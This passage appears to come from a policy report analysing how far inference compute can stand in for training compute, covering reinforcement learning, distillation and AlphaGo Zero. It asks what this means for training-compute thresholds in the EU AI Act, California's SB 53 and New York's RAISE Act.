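Most later figures nevertheless go back to this study. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats its rule of thumb that each technique saves around one order of magnitude. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of Ord's paper, cites both the study and the work on Hex that the study extended. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which Villalobos co-wrote, takes two of its three expectations. Their agreement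 on the rate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Pistillo and Villalobos also apply the 2023 study's estimates more broadly than the study did. They present trading two to three orders of magnitude of inference compute for about two of training compute as the usual case, but the study limited this estimate to tasks with a suitable structure. They apply the estimate of five to six orders of inference for three to four of training to "math and coding", but the study found this only for code and formal proofs and saw a plateau in other mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos's own chart of a maths benchmark shows that ten times as many attempts were worth about five times as much training compute, or about 1.4 orders of inference per order of training.

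In their worked example, they raise the inference compute of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP and call this three orders of magnitude, though it is four. Their conclusion still holds, because at their rate three orders of magnitude of inference compute would be worth about two of training compute, enough to carry the model past the EU's threshold. A more serious error is that they define inference compute per request, but 10¹¹ FLOP is roughly what a model of this kind needs for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is already three orders of magnitude above their baseline.

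### Can a 10²⁴ model match a 10²⁷ one?

Ord suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Four orders of magnitude of inference compute would then replace three of training compute, or about 1.33 for each one.

He offered this as an illustration and did not test it. He used a rate from earlier work, in which a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. Four tenfold increases would therefore multiply the effective training compute by 3⁴, or 81, at the lower end of that range and by 10⁴, or 10,000, at the upper end. The 10²⁴ model would then perform like one trained with between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. The lower figure is above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ threshold in the former American order.

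It is less certain that the rate holds for four steps in a row. Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference to replace three orders of magnitude of training compute only where answers are easy to check, and thought this would take at least five orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord himself wrote that gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude, and thought that getting past such a plateau would take substantial research and engineering, not just more compute.

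### Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of newer models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same tradeoff between training and inference compute in data on newer models, including reasoning models. He wrote the paper as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit would be easier to evade if a small amount of inference compute could replace a large amount of training compute.

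He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. The data covered GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, a test of long-context reasoning and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. He arranged the results in a grid, with bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide and eight bands of token use, and averaged the ten best scores in each cell. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and the cells with similar scores formed rough L-shapes.

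To get a rate, he read off how many tokens each band needed to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He called the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude and noted that it agreed with Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

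| Source | Kind of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training replaced (orders of magnitude) | Inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 | 1–2 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sequential or divisible tasks | 2–3 | about 2 | 1–1.5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Cheap checking, many attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1.25–2 |
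| Ord | Not specified | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | Science questions | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | Science questions | 1.16 (tokens) | 1 | 1.16 |

Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates are close to Ord's, although he thought his results slightly undermined Ord's example. If replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, replacing three would take about 16,000 times as much inference, close to Ord's 10,000. At 1.16 orders, it would take only about 3,000 times as much. The two disagree about how much training compute inference can replace. Ruiloba Portilla believes that a model's training compute limits what inference can add, and that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would reach its limit well before it performed like one trained with 10²⁷.

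Counting tokens also overstates the inference compute needed, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, a model trained with ten times as much compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Generating fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger model used. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. At that ratio, fourteen times as many tokens would take about ten times as much inference compute. In this comparison, either ratio means that about one order of magnitude or less of extra inference compute would replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

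The method supports this figure only loosely. Two bands that are nominally an order of magnitude apart can contain models whose training compute differs by a factor of 3 or of 30, and for most closed models the training compute is an outside estimate. The models in the two bands also differ in age, design and post-training, so the comparison does not show what happens when one model is given more inference compute. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If the token counts cover one pass through them, the larger models wrote about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. That difference, between a short answer and an ordinary chain of reasoning, is far smaller than a 10,000-fold increase.

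Ruiloba Portilla says his main limitation is scarce data, and that the tests lean towards science and other subjects with checkable answers. His data also leave out repeated sampling and filtering, the technique with the longest spans in the 2023 study, so any plateau in his charts applies only to single runs.

### How the exchange varies with the task

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since OpenAI released them on the same day with the same reasoning settings. Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each model's score rose with the logarithm of the tokens it used. The larger model scored higher throughout, but how much more it gained from extra tokens varied widely between tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks,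 the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla calculated each rate of gain from only two points, the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

The larger model tended to gain more on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model was already doing well on the easier ones, leaving less for training to add. At one point he concludes that inference replaces training best on harder and longer tasks, but his results suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each extra token, extra tokens widen the gap between the models, and the smaller one cannot catch up by thinking longer.

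Theoretical work gives reasons to expect this pattern. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified system that draws several candidate answers and picks one with a reward model. When the reward model is good and the task easy enough, extra compute helps more if spent on inference than on training, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses another simplified model, in which training affects how quickly failures decline with repeated attempts. As long as more training still speeds up that decline, the best split of a fixed budget gives training a larger share than a calculation that ignores this effect would.

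*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) treats reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of skills that the model has learned. It derives the familiar linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of compute, and finds that the best way to use inference compute depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. All three models are deliberately simple, so they help explain why the exchange rate between training and inference compute varies, but they can't give its value for a real system.

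### When small models match large ones

Direct comparisons between small and large models have produced more dramatic results. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on two sets of maths problems, and that a model with 7 billion parameters beat o1. Taken at face value, these results would mean that inference compute can replace far more than one or two orders of magnitude of training compute.

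However, the small models used up to 256 attempts or a step-by-step search, with a reward model scoring their work. When the reward model was poorly matched, search did worse than a simple majority vote. The reward models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, so some were much larger than the models whose work they scored. The 405-billion-parameter model wrote a single chain of reasoning without a reward model. The 7-billion-parameter model that beat o1 had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Some of the training compute that the small models appeared to save had therefore gone into other models.

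*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs no separate judge. The model writes a pool of answers to a problem, then receives random groups of them and writes an improved answer from each group. The new answers form the next pool, and the process repeats for several rounds. Even an answer with a wrong conclusion may contain a correct step that the model can reuse. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at its high setting on tests of maths, programming, general reasoning and factual knowledge.

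Larger models benefit from the same technique. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with pools of 16 answers, groups of four and ten rounds. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that combining parallel answers improved both Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large open model, and two models with 4 billion parameters. The owner of a large model can therefore use the technique to regain the lead. But for a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability, a small model that reaches the necessary level is still a concern, even if larger models are further ahead.

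Goemans and colleagues' other example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Gemini 3 on several benchmarks using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although Gemini 3 is the better model overall. Without a figure for Gemini 3's training compute, the result can't show how much training compute the extra tokens replaced. Goemans and colleagues say that inference can offset pre-training only "within limits", and they argue more broadly that governance should look beyond the model.

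The result can also depend on which large model is used for comparison. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), several small open models wrote programs for machine-learning competitions and improved them over many rounds. Together they matched the final score of Llama 3.3 70B in 21 of 22 competitions, at a median cost of $0.10, compared with $0.49 for the larger model. They matched Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B in only 5. Llama 3.3 70B was a weak baseline. It was no better at the median than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the small models' starting program had already matched it in 9 of the competitions.

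### Are the plateaus moving?

In the example of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, the plateaus matter more than small differences in the rate. Ruiloba Portilla divided his data into half-year periods and found that newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens. Their scores also generally peaked at higher token counts, with the long-context test as the main exception. Extra tokens still brought diminishing gains in every period, and the slopes showed no common trend. On AIME they became steadily flatter, perhaps because the best scores were approaching 100 per cent.

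The runs with the most tokens come from different models than the runs with fewer, so these peaks don't show where any single model stops improving. A weak model that uses many tokens can also lower the average at the high end. Ruiloba Portilla considered his data too limited to show whether, among models with similar training compute, the gains diminish more slowly than before. That would be the most useful thing to know, because it would separate the effect of using inference better from the effect of more training.

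Ord argued that developers are extending the range, pointing out that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, so the comparison does not show that either could keep improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

More training can move a plateau. According to Epoch AI, no amount of inference could solve many of METR's tasks before further reinforcement learning. In such cases, extra inference depends on extra training and does not replace it. New ways of using a finished model can also move the plateau, as recursive self-aggregation did without changing the model's parameters. Someone who downloads a model's weights can apply such a method years after the developer has finished testing.

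### One costly task or wide use

The value of replacing training with inference depends on how often someone uses the model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) makes the comparison at equal total compute. Suppose a small model has N parameters and a large one M times as many. Developers train both on P tokens, and over its lifetime the large model writes Q tokens. The large model then uses 6MNP + 2MNQ FLOP in total. The small model uses 6NP for training and, if it spends k times as much inference as it would for the same number of tokens, 2NQk for inference. The totals are equal when

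k = M + 3(P/Q)(M − 1)

If the large model has 14 times as many parameters as the small one, about the ratio in the experiments, the small model can use 404 times its normal inference when lifetime output is a tenth of the training data. The allowance falls to 53 times when output equals the training data, and to 18 times when output is ten times the training data. In the experiments, extra inference generally beat the larger model when output was smaller than the training data, but the result also depended on how difficult the questions were.

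The same arithmetic applies to Ord's example. If both models had 20 training tokens per parameter, the 10²⁴ model would have about 91 billion parameters and the 10²⁷ model about 2.9 trillion. If the smaller model used 10,000 times the compute of a 1,000-token answer, it would need 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is some 300 times as much as the larger model needs for 1,000 tokens, but only about an hour and a half of work for a single A100 at its rated speed. Training the smaller model instead of the larger one would save almost 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for roughly 550 million such tasks. A hundred difficult tasks would use a negligible share of that saving, but a service with 300 million users who each asked one such question a day would use it up in less than two days.

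*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) expresses this as a break-even volume, the difference in training cost divided by the difference in cost per token. Below that volume, the model that is cheaper to train is the better choice despite costing more to run. Above it, developers gain from extra training. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives a simple case in which training and inference each use 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer can double its output either by running twice as many copies or by doubling the training compute and keeping inference compute the same. Either way, the total is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

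Developers of widely used models have mostly chosen more training. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, though 20 would have made good use of the training compute alone. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that model size, relative to the size that gets the most from the training compute, falls by 42% each year. Training smaller models on more data increases the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a popular product is more likely to cross a training-compute threshold than a specialised system of equal ability.

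The gap in the threshold is therefore widest for people who need high performance on only a few tasks. Ord mentions someone with stolen weights who wants information for a chemical or biological weapon. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking and chip design as the important areas where automatic checking might work. Checking affects how far inference can go. A program can run an attack against a copy of the target thousands of times and record which attempts succeed, but no program can reliably confirm that a pathogen would work as designed. A weak model with a very large amount of inference compute would therefore still leave its user with many plausible pathogen designs and no easy way to choose among them.

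## What happens when inference compute is spent inside training?

Users pay for inference one task at a time, but a developer can also run a model heavily before release and train on its outputs. Some of the ability that the extra inference brought out then ends up in the weights, and later users get it without paying for that inference. This blurs the line between training and inference, because the inference is part of the training process.

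### A step of reinforcement learning

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at every problem in a batch, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the training software updates the weights. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides a run's compute into these three stages and argues that researchers should report the compute for each stage along with the total. A larger model uses more compute per token, so a fixed budget allows fewer attempts or fewer updates.

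By rules of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more, because the software runs the model over the token again, forwards and backwards. If the grader is a simple program and the developer trains once on every attempt, inference makes up a quarter of the operations. Using a grading model as large as the one in training would add another two operations per parameter and raise the share to 40 per cent. The share also rises when developers discard attempts, which they may do often because the model learns little from problems it always solves or always fails. With a simple grader and training on one attempt in ten, inference would make up 77 per cent of the operations.

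Inference takes up even more of the chips' time, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading weights from memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's rated speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 per cent, though their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning. If generation ran at 10 per cent of its rated speed and the updates at 30 per cent, each would take half the time, even with no attempts discarded.

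DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few well-known reasoning models for which outsiders can estimate these quantities. Epoch AI cites an estimate that its reinforcement learning produced about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 per cent of the compute used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Because the model uses 37 billion parameters per token, generating the tokens would have taken about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP and training on them about 4.4 × 10²³, which together match the estimate.

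Not every estimate counts both generation and training updates. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplied 90 steps by 64 problems, 8 attempts and a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt to get about 460 million tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that gives 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 14 billion parameters. Adding the two operations for generation raises the figure to about 5 × 10¹⁹. The difference is trivial for a run this small, but it would matter for a model that used most of its compute on reinforcement learning.

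### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. The model that writes it can be much larger than the one that learns from it. If the larger model has ten times as many active parameters, generating each token takes 20 operations per parameter of the smaller model, and training on it takes six. If the developer keeps one text in five, generation takes about 17 times as much compute as training on the result. Most projects mix synthetic text with human text and may reuse it, which lowers the ratio. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4. Epoch AI puts the compute used to generate that data at about 25 per cent of phi-4's pre-training compute, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

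Ord sees a shortage of good text as the main reason to use inference compute to generate pre-training data. The internet holds about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but much of it is poor. A developer can have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, test them automatically and add the best to the next model's pre-training data. Essays are harder to check, but a model could write many, edit them heavily and select among them. If this only supplied more text for larger pre-training runs, Ord thinks it would matter little for governance, since developers would return to the scaling regulators already had in mind.

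Models now also produce more than text for training. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Kimi K2 used models to create practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. It is hard to say how many of the operations in such a pipeline count as training the final model.

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from a stronger one, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it chose. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the language model BERT's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. Regulators who count only the student's training miss most of the compute involved, which also includes the teacher's training and the inference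 that produced the teacher's outputs.

Distillation also explains why some models reason well after very little reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored similarly to DeepSeek-R1 and o1 on benchmarks, although Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Before that, Nvidia had trained it on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. Developers can also distil a competitor's model without the competitor's consent. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude.

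### Does a sum of training compute still measure anything useful?

In a 2025 essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI argued that the sum of pre-training and post-training compute was becoming a worse proxy for capability. Pre-training had once made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total, so it hardly mattered how the rest was counted. By 2025 post-training compute was growing quickly, and an operation spent on reasoning training seemed to add much more capability than one spent on further pre-training.

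Its main example was the step from GPT-4o to o1 at its high setting. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard MATH problems, while the additional training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o. The gains also include the effect of longer reasoning at the time of use, which weakens the claim about how productive the training was but makes total training compute look like an even worse guide to what the finished system can do.

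Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, or between 250-fold and 10,000-fold a year, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast for long. In an earlier analysis, Epoch had expected it to catch up with total training compute by 2026 and then slow to the same growth rate as the total.

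The first part of that forecast has come true for at least some developers. Grok 4 had reached parity by July 2025, according to xAI's launch chart. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model trained with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pre-trained model. Post-training used more compute than pre-training that base model had. For the later Composer 2.5, built on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, Cursor used 85 per cent of the compute for additional training and reinforcement learning combined.

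| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 | about 100%, by xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% (all post-training) |

Cursor specialises in programming and starts from other companies' models, so its ratios may not hold for general models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached parity. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a 2026 report by Kourabi and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described the leading laboratories as intensely focused on scaling reinforcement learning.

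OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, which is a problem for using training compute as a proxy. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to put more into post-training, which brought better returns at the time but which OpenAI could not quickly scale to the size of GPT-4.5's whole run. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, and thought that GPT-5 had probably needed more compute overall, counting experiments.

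Leaving out experiments omits a lot of compute in any case. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the shares were 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending rather than operations, but the final runs took less than half in all three cases.

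### Ord's case that reinforcement learning is inefficient

Epoch AI worried that operations spent on reinforcement learning were worth more than a simple sum implies, whereas Ord argues that they will soon be worth much less. He relies partly on an estimate that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI has questioned that estimate. Ord makes a separate argument, based on how much information reinforcement learning provides, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

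In pre-training, the model predicts each token and then receives the correct one. Ord estimates that this provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on a task with a right or wrong outcome, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long agent task, and then receive at most one bit, which indicates whether it succeeded. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, DeepSeek-R1's 2 trillion tokens would have made up 200 million attempts and yielded no more than 25 megabytes of information. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens could yield more than 5 terabytes.

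These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that a grader can give partial credit, and that knowing a proof works may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless forum comment. Reinforcement learning has worked well despite the small amount of information it provides. His explanation is that it teaches narrow skills in depth, whereas pre-training gives a model some ability in thousands of areas that nobody specifically targeted. If he is right, strong results on the tasks a developer trained for will be weaker evidence of the model's other abilities than they used to be.

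Scaling up reinforcement learning also raises total training compute much more once it is no longer a small addition. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Ord supposes that this raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, for a gain equivalent to using about three times as many reasoning tokens. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. He estimates that matching a jump such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is infeasible.

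Grok 4 is the obvious test case, but the figures are poor. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that xAI claimed to have used ten times as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements were often vague. It also estimates total training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run it knew of. The H100-hour and FLOP estimates can both be right only if the chips averaged about 57 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI elsewhere gives 30 to 40 per cent as typical of large training runs. Lower-precision arithmetic could explain part of the difference.

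It is also unclear what xAI's chart measured. If the two stages took equal chip time but reinforcement learning ran at a third of the speed, then reinforcement learning would have accounted for only a quarter of the operations, or about 1.25 × 10²⁶ of Epoch AI's total. That is close to the 10²⁶ that Ord gives for Grok 4's post-training. Ord thought that so much extra training had not improved the model significantly, though he called this evidence inconclusive.

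The two arguments are compatible. A small amount of reinforcement learning on a strong base model can add a lot of ability, so a plain sum of training operations understates what the model can do. Further reinforcement learning adds less and less, so after a very large amount the same sum can overstate the model's ability. A regulator might try to correct for this by weighting each kind of operation separately, but the right weight seems to change with the size of the run.

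Two studies looked at how best to divide a fixed budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew, because a poorly pre-trained model could not make good use of reinforcement learning. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share first rises and then falls, but pre-training always gets the most. The first result comes from a model with 20 million parameters and the second from a simplified mathematical model, so neither gives a figure for a frontier system, but they do make a fixed weight hard to defend.

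### AlphaGo Zero

A developer who trains a model on its own best work can repeat the process with the improved model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using extra inference to get better results from a model, and distillation means training the model to produce those results without the extra inference. The standard example is DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero, and Ord describes how it worked.

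The program began with a randomly initialised neural network. Given a board position, the network estimated which moves were promising and how likely each side was to win. Before each move, a search procedure called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, so the program played better than it would have with the network alone. The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network guided the search in the next round, and that search produced still better moves to train on.

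After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It plateaued after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds if each round had 25,000 games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
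| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

The network alone had reached professional strength without seeing a human game, but search still added 2,130 Elo points. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so the network without search would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Forty days of distillation had moved a great deal of ability into the weights, but the program still needed search at the time of use to play its best.

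### Do language models follow the same path?

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are simple enough to simulate exactly, every game ends with a clear result, and looking further ahead usually improves a move. Language models have comparable checks for proofs and some programs but not for most other work. If a model trains on amplified answers that nobody can check, it may reinforce its own mistakes.

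Ordinary reinforcement learning already resembles one half of the loop. Sampling many attempts and grading them amplifies the model, and the update trains it to produce attempts like the successful ones. But the model learns to write the long chain of reasoning, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned to choose a good move without the search. To follow AlphaGo Zero fully, each generation of a language model would have to answer directly about as well as the previous one did after long reasoning, and then improve further by reasoning.

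There are signs of individual rounds of this loop. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* points out that even the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 did well on the 2025 AIME, which suggests that xAI had trained it on the outputs of reasoning models. Epoch AI also notes that what models can work out in a single pass, without writing any steps, appears to be growing exponentially. A working loop should produce such growth, but Epoch AI doesn't think reinforcement learning is driving the trend, which may instead depend on larger models.

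Ruiloba Portilla looked for the conditions that would make the loop affordable. Besides the trend towards smaller models trained on more data, he found that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index at a given score had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. This should have made it much cheaper to generate long chains of reasoning as training data. He concluded that the conditions were in place, although his data could not show whether any company was running the loop.

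This is weak evidence, because developers would make the same choices just to serve customers cheaply. The rate of decline is also uncertain. A weighted average of his estimates gives a 32,000-fold decline a year, or 27-fold without one group of models that includes the very expensive o1. He calculated costs from the prices companies charge, which can fall for commercial reasons.

The strongest reason for doubt is that, as of October 2025, Ord had not seen any lab use the full loop successfully on a language model, although the idea had been public since 2017. He wrote that the loop could be stopped if distillation plateaued after a few rounds, if each round needed a larger model, or if the engineering took years. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below a certain size cannot learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data.

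Newer results don't settle whether using each model's reasoning to train the next can sustain a long run of improvement like AlphaGo Zero's. Composer 1.5 shows that a company can keep improving one pre-trained model with much more reinforcement learning, but not that the model needs less reasoning to reach the same answers. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the chance that a 20-million-parameter model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose sharply at first and then more slowly. For the loop to continue, amplification must keep solving problems that were out of reach before, and in that small model it did so less and less. So far, the evidence supports only the occasional use of one model's reasoning to train the next, at least in subjects with checkable answers.

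### Stronger models inside the company

Even a few rounds could widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about. The amplified system may be too expensive to sell but well worth running as a teacher, in which case the public sees only the student model. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a larger one, Behemoth, and released them while Behemoth was still in training.

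Ord warns that a company could make its best model substantially more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. A compute threshold might not help, because even if inference during training counted towards it, Ord reads the EU's rules as starting oversight only when the company puts the model on the market. Until then, policymakers would have to guess at the state of the art, and the public could not try the systems it was supposed to have views on. The eventual release would be a greater shock. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

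The size of the gap at any moment is hard to estimate. Denain and Wu's figures show that companies spend heavily on work that never appears as a released model, but an unknown share of that spending goes to failed experiments and small tests. They also think it likely that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai either released their largest models of 2025 or built their private commercial models on the same foundations. That suggests the gap was modest among the models those companies sold in 2025, but it reveals little about models kept entirely for internal use.

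### Spreading the work over many sites

Inference inside training also makes large training runs less dependent on large data centres. In conventional pre-training, the chips all train the same set of weights and exchange corrections to every weight after each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, that is up to 140 gigabytes per exchange. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost two minutes to carry it, and a run has many thousands of steps, so developers keep the chips close together.

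Attempts in reinforcement learning are independent, so a distant site can generate them if it receives a fresh copy of the weights from time to time. It sends back only text and scores. At four bytes per token, a 10,000-token attempt is 40 kilobytes. All 2 trillion tokens from DeepSeek-R1's training would be 8 terabytes, which the same connection could carry in under two hours. Synthetic data is even easier to produce remotely, because the model that writes it doesn't need to change.

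There is little direct evidence that companies already divide the work between distant sites. Ord makes the point about distance only for inference after release. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* says reinforcement learning needs quite different infrastructure from pre-training. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how a partner company, Fireworks, supplied distributed infrastructure for Cursor's training, but "distributed" can also mean spread across many machines in one building.

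How much work a developer could move to other sites depends on the share of attempts it learns from. If it learns from every attempt, three quarters of the operations are updates, which would normally stay in one place. If it learns from one attempt in ten, more than three quarters of the operations can go elsewhere, and an inspector who watched only the main site would see less than a quarter of the run's operations. The other sites would be generating text, as they would for paying customers. But moving the work would increase the risk of theft, because every site that generates attempts needs a working copy of the newest weights.

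## How do the laws in force treat inference compute?

Under the main European, American and British rules that use training-compute thresholds, the compute a model uses to answer customers does not trigger any duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) marks all of these rules "silent" on inference, and others make the same claim, which is right about what triggers the duties. But in the European Union, inference that a developer runs while building a model can count towards the threshold, and developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks.

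| Rule and status | Threshold | What counts towards it | Who falls under it | Inference after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including private synthetic data | Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | Does not count, but signatories of the Code must consider it in risk assessments |
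| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Developers of such models, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Does not count |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Training | Large developers of such models | Does not count |
| US Executive Order 14110, rescinded January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations for a model, 10²⁰ per second for a computing cluster | Training; unclear for fine-tuning | Companies with such models or clusters | Does not count |

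### The European threshold is a presumption

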